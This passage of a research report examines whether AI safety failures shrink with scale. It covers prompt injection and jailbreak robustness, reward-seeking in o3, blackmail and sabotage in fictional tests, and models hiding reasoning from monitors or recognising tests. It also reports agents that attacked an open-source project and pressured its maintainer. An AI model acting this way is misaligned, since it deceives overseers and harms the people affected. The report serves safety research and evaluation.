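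Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c) × (1 − a(c))

Only the first term of the Brier score measures calibration. The second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy, even if its confidence is poorly calibrated. A forecaster who used the Brier score would conclude that scale fixes calibration, when scale may only be improving accuracy.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) partly replicated the study with 53 models and 48 usable benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to ability than to other benchmarks for the same concept. The relationship with ability was strongly negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held for models from before and after October 2024.

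*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that eight safety benchmarks measure three separate things: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Truthfulness was almost independent of strictness. A forecast therefore has to name a specific failure, because safety as a whole has no single trend.

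### What the correlations can't separate

Released models differ in their safety training as well as their size, so a correlation across them doesn't show that scale is the cause. Ren and colleagues partly checked this with 27 base models, which had not been trained as chat assistants. The correlation was 70% for TruthfulQA and −66% for sycophancy, so safety training can't fully explain those two correlations. But base models from different developers also differ in data and design.

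Differences between developers can be large. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, calculated correlations separately for the six developers with at least four models in their sample. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average was −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. These averages rest on few models per developer, but the study also includes two models whose difference in safety can't be explained by size. Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B have the same number of parameters and similar scores on a hard science test (47% and 50%). On a test of refusing or failing to carry out harmful tasks, where 1 is safest, the older model scored 0.78 and the newer one 0.39.

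*XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports a similar problem with ten leading models tested in ten languages. Across the 100 model-language pairs, models with better general knowledge in a language resisted attacks better (a correlation of −0.47 between knowledge and attack success). The correlation shrank to −0.03 after the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, so a model that was unusually good at a language was no safer in it.

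Like the forecasts by Ruan and colleagues, a high correlation therefore suggests that a property will keep improving as models do, but not that the failure is scale-bound.

Testing the effect of scale itself requires models of several sizes trained in nearly the same way. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) tested seven base models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. From the smallest to the largest, the share of false answers on TruthfulQA fell from 53% to 12%, while agreement with an opinion stated in the prompt rose from 61% to 96%. The share of risky answers to questions about power, wealth and survival stayed between 37% and 48%. So the correlation method correctly predicted the direction of change for truthfulness and sycophancy, at least in this family.

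### Truthfulness: a decline that reversed

In 2021, larger language models tended to be less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while a version with 6.7 billion parameters answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The best model tested gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person.

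Lin and colleagues blamed the training objective, so in this report's terms they thought the failure was objective-bound. They reasoned that a model trained to predict web text should learn the misconceptions in it, and that a better predictor should repeat them more faithfully.

Lin and colleagues had two reasons to worry that the decline in truthfulness with model size was an artefact. They had dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which biased the test against it. They also counted vague replies such as "no comment" as true, and small models gave more uninformative answers. But GPT-Neo/J showed the same decline, even though no questions had been dropped based on its answers, and larger models also did worse at choosing between given answers. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia,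 so the form of the questions didn't cause the decline.

The trend began to reverse within months. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that larger models in DeepMind's Gopher family were more accurate on TruthfulQA when the prompt listed the possible answers. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, was also trained only to predict the next token. It used roughly the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and about four times as much training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that Chinchilla scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA without examples in the prompt, compared with Gopher's 29.5%.

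In *Lying Is Just a Phase*, Amin (2026) compared 63 base models from 16 families and found that truthfulness usually falls and then rises as models get larger. The turning point ranged from about 0.1 billion parameters in one family to 7 billion in another. Two families trained on carefully selected data, Phi and Qwen3, showed no decline. Better data could explain this, but those families also differ from the others in other ways, and recent training sets may contain questions and answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark.

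Lin and colleagues explicitly predicted only that making GPT-3 or GPT-J five times larger was unlikely to raise scores dramatically, and nothing since has contradicted that. Their diagnosis, which blamed the training objective, has held up less well, because base models trained with the same objective now avoid most of these falsehoods. A likely reason is that the web also contains corrections of popular myths, and a better model can predict from a question's wording whether the myth or the correction should follow.

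### Sycophancy: worse with size, but cheap to correct

Sycophancy has not reversed in the same way. Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger models were more likely to repeat the political views of the person they were talking to. Canale's figure of 96% comes from the same test questions four years later. This is hardly an error for a base model, because if a text begins with someone describing their conservative politics, a conservative answer is a good prediction of what comes next, and a larger model predicts better.

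Canale also measured how much training it takes to remove the behaviour, training each model to give the answer it would have given without the stated opinion until it agreed with that opinion at most 55% of the time. This took 128 to 256 examples at 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the same in two of the three runs at 72 billion. The third run fluctuated around the target and needed many more. A failure that worsens with scale can therefore be easy to fix by changing what training rewards, as the definition of an objective-bound failure would suggest.

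That result covers multiple-choice questions, and the 2,000 test items came from only 55 underlying questions. It doesn't show that a few hundred examples would stop a chatbot from flattering its users in a long conversation. The data were also insufficient to tell whether the resources needed for the correction grow faster or slower than those needed for the models.

### Hallucination and the reward for guessing

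In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues traced hallucination to two sources. The first is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Mohsin and colleagues reached a similar result about arbitrary facts.

The second source is grading. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p then expects p points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance, so it should always guess. Kalai and colleagues proposed telling the model a confidence threshold t and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A guess is then worth

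p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points on average, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models on short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined the other 52%. On accuracy alone, the model with almost three times as many errors looks slightly better. (The two models differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grading.)

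Size alone doesn't seem to make models more willing to express doubt. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the typical confidence small models stated was between 80% and 100% at every size tested. Their calibration improved with scale because their accuracy rose towards that confidence. Errors will therefore keep falling on questions a model can learn to answer, but it will probably keep guessing on questions it can't answer until developers reward it for stopping.

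Anyone forecasting hallucination needs to specify which error rate they mean. The share of all questions answered wrongly falls when a model answers more questions correctly, but also when it declines more of them. A developer can already meet almost any target for that share with a model that declines nearly every question, so the target also needs a minimum share of correct answers.

### Adversarial robustness against a growing attacker

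For jailbreaks and similar attacks, the error rate depends on the attacker's budget as well as the developer's. The table from Ren and colleagues offers some evidence for this. More capable models did much better on ANLI, whose misleading sentences were fixed in advance, but somewhat worse against jailbreaks.

In 2024 Nikolaus Howe and colleagues measured how scale affects attacks on text classifiers, such as spam filters, built from Pythia models of many sizes. Without special training, larger classifiers weren't consistently harder to fool. Adversarial training, which adds examples of attacks to the training data, worked with fewer examples on larger models, but each example took more compute.

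Canale reanalysed their data to find the compute needed to bring the success rate of one strong attack below 10%. For the spam filters, this compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. The compute used for the original training grew in proportion to N, so the defence fell from about 0.3% of that compute for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The larger models also went through fewer rounds of adversarial training, which may have made the trend look better than it is.

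This result applies to a known attack of fixed strength. When the classifiers had trained only on a weaker kind of attack, no model kept the stronger attack's success rate below 10%, and the best results were between 15% and 35%. Howe and colleagues also found that extra compute helped attackers more than it helped defenders using adversarial training at every model size they studied, although they thought larger models might eventually give defenders the advantage.

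Chatbots show the same gap between resisting known attacks and resisting attacks in general. Wang and colleagues tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025 with a published jailbreak, and 11 refused every harmful request. No model had a perfect score averaged over three published jailbreaks. The correlation between ability and jailbreak resistance was +0.08 for 21 of these models and +0.34 after the researchers added 20 more. Ren and colleagues had found negative correlations in 2024. The studies used different attacks, so the change may not be a real trend, but a correlation that varies this much is a poor basis for a long-range forecast.

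Scale can improve robustness against an attack whose method and budget are specified, if the developer trains the model for it. Nobody has shown this for attackers who see the defence and adapt, which are the attackers most developers worry about.

### Prompt injection: instructions and data in one stream

A prompt injection succeeds when, for example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page and the assistant obeys a sentence on the page telling it to do something else. The user's request and the page reach the network as one sequence of tokens, and a word has the same starting vector whoever wrote it. Anwar and colleagues listed the lack of robust privilege levels within a model's input as an open security problem.

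This closely resembles character-blindness, where a token's number doesn't directly show its letters. In both cases, the model can usually still infer the information from its input. Chat models receive special markers where each turn or document begins, and a developer can stop outside text from containing those markers. A network could then work out the source of every word, but it is unclear whether it will learn to do so reliably, the way PaLM learned to spell.

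The parallel between image text and prompt injection fails because people can accept a higher error rate in image text. A generator that misspells 1% of signs is good enough for most purposes. But if a prompt injection works 1% of the time, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Egor Zverev and colleagues proposed a way to measure the confusion in 2024. They put a harmless extra instruction either among the user's instructions or inside the text to be processed, and checked whether the model carried it out. Their separation score is

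(cases where the model obeys it as an instruction but ignores it as data) ÷ (cases where the model obeys it as an instruction)

No model they tested scored high. Rewording the prompt and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful.

Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on the effect of model size from a test in which an assistant reads tool output containing planted instructions. The table shows the share of attacks that failed for the smallest and largest models they list in each of four series.

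| Series | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 (nano and full) | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Amazon Nova (Lite and Pro) | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Mistral (Nemo and Large) | 0.34 | 0.81 |

Model size made no consistent difference, and the smallest GPT-4.1 did far better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The figures count only valid responses, which some models gave well under half the time, and each model ran only once. Even so, how a developer trains a model seems to matter more than how many parameters it has.

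OpenAI researchers had argued in 2024 that training can solve much of the problem. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Eric Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and the user's over anything in outside text. The model became much more robust, even against kinds of attack it hadn't seen in training, and lost little general ability. The high scores of OpenAI's later models fit this account but don't prove it.

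*ASIDE* (Zverev et al., 2025) changes the architecture instead. It rotates the starting vector of every data token by 90 degrees, replacing each pair of numbers (x, y) in the vector with (−y, x). The rotation keeps all lengths and all angles between data tokens, so it preserves the relations between words. But each data token is now at right angles to the same word in an instruction, since x × (−y) + y × x = 0. The network can therefore tell the two apart from the first layer on, and the change adds no parameters.

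After the same fine-tuning, models with the rotation separated instructions from data much better than ordinary models and were about as useful. They also resisted prompt injections better, even without training on attacks. This comparison is the nearest equivalent to the 2022 experiment with text encoders that take letters as input, because it changes only one component. To find how much larger an ordinary model must be to match the rotation's benefit, researchers would have to train both designs at several sizes and test them against attackers who know about the rotation.

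Even perfectly labeling the source of each word would not fully solve prompt injection. Users often want an assistant to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps of a recipe or the requests in an email, so the model has to judge which ones the user would endorse. Outside text can also mislead an assistant with false claims that contain no instructions. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit the damage a deceived model can do. For example, an assistant that needs approval to send email or spend money is safer even if it is just as susceptible to injections.

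## 2025 to 2026: safety failures that training strengthens or hides

Unlike a misspelling in a generated image, a safety failure can disappear from test results while the model still has it, for example because the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. If a failure occurs at rate E in real use and a test detects a share d of the cases, the measured rate is E × d. If E stays at 10% while d falls from 80% to 30%, the measured rate falls from 8% to 3%, and a curve fitted to these results would forecast further progress even though the real failure rate hasn't changed.

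### Learning to please the grader

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (often an automated program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which researchers call reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't detect reward-seeking as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, because both kinds of model then behave identically.

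Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader favours a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants and never show an AI system acting on it, so the model has no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then write code, and the researchers count how often each style f appears:

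gap = logit R(grader wants f, users don't) − logit R(users want f, grader doesn't)

Here R is the share of programs that use style f, and logit p = log(p/(1 − p)). A positive gap means the model sides with its grader.

The second party is necessary because a model that learns only about its grader may infer that users want the same thing. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, since a capable model might disbelieve them or treat them as a test. To check the method, they trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests, perhaps because its training had not fully overcome the original model's preferences.

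The researchers then examined four snapshots from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Over the run, the model increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The differences in how strongly it favored the other three changed much less, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

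A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Taught that the grader rewards finishing the task | Taught that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

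On the logit scale, the gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. Someone who looked only at the last column would conclude that more training made o3 more honest.

By the definitions used for image generators, this looks like an objective-bound failure, since more training of the same kind made it worse. Adding more tasks may not help either. A model that correctly guesses what each grader rewards will get full marks on the new tasks too, so training on those scores doesn't penalize the habit.

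The evidence for growth comes from a single run, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get their documents to work and warn that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up, though Olmo may also just be different.

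Google DeepMind found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) rather than reinforcement learning. So although the o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, it is a poor basis for predicting the size of the increase in another company's model.

### How a trait spreads without a direct reward

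Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers had mostly discussed these pressures in words.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, a result from evolutionary biology. Let sᵢ say how strongly answer i shows a trait, and suppose one round of training changes the answer's probability in proportion to a weight wᵢ, which is larger for better-scoring answers. Then

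change in the average trait = Cov(w, s) / average w

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with more of the trait tend to have larger weights. The grader doesn't need to look for the trait at all.

For example, suppose that 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and that the grader passes 60% of flattering answers and 50% of the others. If the weights equal these pass rates, the average weight is 0.52 and the covariance is 0.016, so the share of flattering answers rises by 3.1 points in one round. After ten rounds it reaches 61%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* shows the same pattern in a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Traits became more common if they correlated positively with reward and less common if they correlated negatively, although the reward function did not include any of them.

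Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, at a fixed amount of compute, favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. A rough calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose each environment has its own shortcut, which a model tries in 1% of its attempts there. The model also reasons about what the grader wants in 0.01% of its attempts in every environment, and both strategies always earn a reward. In a million attempts spread evenly over K environments, each shortcut earns 10,000/K rewards, while reasoning about the grader earns 100. With more than 100 environments, reasoning about the grader is reinforced more than any single shortcut. If it starts out ten times rarer, this takes more than 1,000 environments.

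In this calculation, plotting the number of environments needed against the starting rate on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. *Physics of RL* analyses a more careful toy model and also finds a nearly straight boundary. Neither calculation shows where the boundary lies for a real model, whose tasks overlap and whose strategies don't always succeed.

To test the framework as a forecasting tool, researchers must predict trait rates before a training run instead of explaining them afterwards. The Price equation describes one round exactly if the weights are known, but a long-range forecast also requires knowing how the covariance will change. Researchers could measure the covariance early in a run, publish predictions for later snapshots and compare them with a simple extension of the trend so far. The predictions should include traits expected to decline or stay rare, so that false alarms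 count against the method.

The prediction about variety needs its own experiment. Researchers could train copies of one model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments with the same total compute, and measure reward-seeking with contrasting beliefs as Højmark and colleagues did. Forecasts could still miss rare traits. If none of the sampled answers shows a trait, the measured covariance is zero, so the forecast is no change even if the trait would spread quickly once it appeared. Forecasts from small models have the same weakness when every small model scores zero.

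### Failures that drop out of sight

A penalty can hide a failure instead of removing it. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty depends partly on what the model writes in its reasoning. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. In an invented example, openly discussed shortcuts might fall from 30% to 10% of attempts, while unmentioned ones rise from 10% to 35%. A monitor that read only the reasoning would show a large improvement, although the total had risen from 40% to 45%.

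Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a penalty. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the notation above, d can fall as models become more capable. A forecaster who compares models of different sizes by reading their reasoning may therefore conclude that scale fixed a failure when it only became harder to see.

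Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its users as a test and wrote the code users would prefer.

Such results can be hard to interpret, as tests of hacking show. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge and access to the live internet. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes the institute's count of 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

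If a newer model attacked less often in the same challenge, the result would be easy to misread, because the model might be better behaved in general or only better at recognising tests.

Recognising a test could bias the result in either direction. A model might behave well to satisfy an evaluator, or it might attack more freely because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. In four separate incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. If Claude believed it was in a simulation, it might have attacked more often than it would have if it had known the targets were real.

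Anthropic had met a similar problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda attributes the drop to the model recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers investigated by steering the model (changing its internal vectors while it runs) to weaken this recognition.

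### Narrow and broad repairs

Sonnet 4.5 may also have scored well because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios much like the tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such training carries over to new situations. Its three main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average across these tests, after fine-tuning on different data.

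| Fine-tuning data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples of that kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right action had only a modest effect, while examples that explained the reasons worked much better. Conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice did as well as the largest set of test-like examples, despite being less like the test and containing about a twenty-eighth of the text. The quality of the answers also mattered a great deal, and misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement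 of how Claude should behave).

Training on test-like scenarios reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits covering a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in those audits overall. Similarly, Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail in the fictional test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had not trained on test-like scenarios.

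This is good evidence that some fixes generalize beyond the examples used to train them. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so we can't tell from it whether the benefits would persist through a run like o3's. The researchers don't claim that their methods prevent a model from gaming its rewards.

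Varying the safety exercises by adding unused tools and more complex instructions made behaviour on the fictional dilemmas improve faster. This doesn't contradict the prediction by van der Weij and colleagues, since variety should favour any strategy that earns rewards across many tasks. That helps only if the graders reward good conduct rather than the appearance of it.

Lindsey's December update is less optimistic, reporting that alignment training often carries over poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible if broad repairs are possible but hard to produce reliably. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some encouraging evidence. In that study, AI agents developed training methods for ten measurable failures, including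 deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark not used in development, in audits with long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Removing the training examples that seem to cause a failure is less reliable. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced blackmail and confusion about dates in a version of Gemini largely to the model that wrote its example answers. Having a different model write the answers to small sets of prompts removed the behaviours, but dropping those prompts did not. So a failure can be data-bound even when searching the examples for bad behaviour doesn't reveal which ones are responsible.

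### Evidence that a failure is gone

A falling failure rate is convincing only if it survives tests on which a resolved failure and a hidden one should give different results.

| Test | If the failure is resolved | If the failure is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Check the model's actions as well as its reasoning | Bad actions become rarer | Mostly the mentions become rarer |
| Teach the model that its grader rewards the bad behaviour | Little change | The behaviour returns |
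| Weaken its internal recognition of tests | Little change | The behaviour returns |
| Use situations unlike the training examples | The behaviour stays rare | It may reappear |

The late o3 snapshot clearly fails the second test because its promise-breaking rate depended heavily on what it had learned about the grader. The fourth test provides evidence that the repair in Sonnet 4.5 is incomplete. If a newer model attacked less often in the UK institute's challenge, the third test would be the most useful one to run, ideally in the same scenario and many times.

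These tests can give false results too. Steering may damage a model enough to cause misbehaviour, so researchers should compare its effects with those of equally large changes in random directions. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the steering may have been too weak, or the model may not have absorbed the documents. Researchers can check for this by running the same procedure on a model in which they have deliberately hidden a failure.

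Researchers can also plant failures in models to measure how much an auditor misses. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI auditor on models with hidden behaviours. With their first two scoring methods, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Scoring investigations by comparing them in pairs worked better, and including models without hidden behaviours kept false alarms rare. They also cite a finding that the auditing systems developers use largely fail on models trained to resist them.

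The lower these detection rates are, the weaker the evidence from a test that finds no failures. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models acting as coding assistants. If n independent runs show no failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 runs. If the auditor would catch only a fifth of failures, the limit rises to 1.5%. If the model also recognises 90% of the runs as tests and always behaves well in those, only 100 runs are informative, and the limit rises to 15%.
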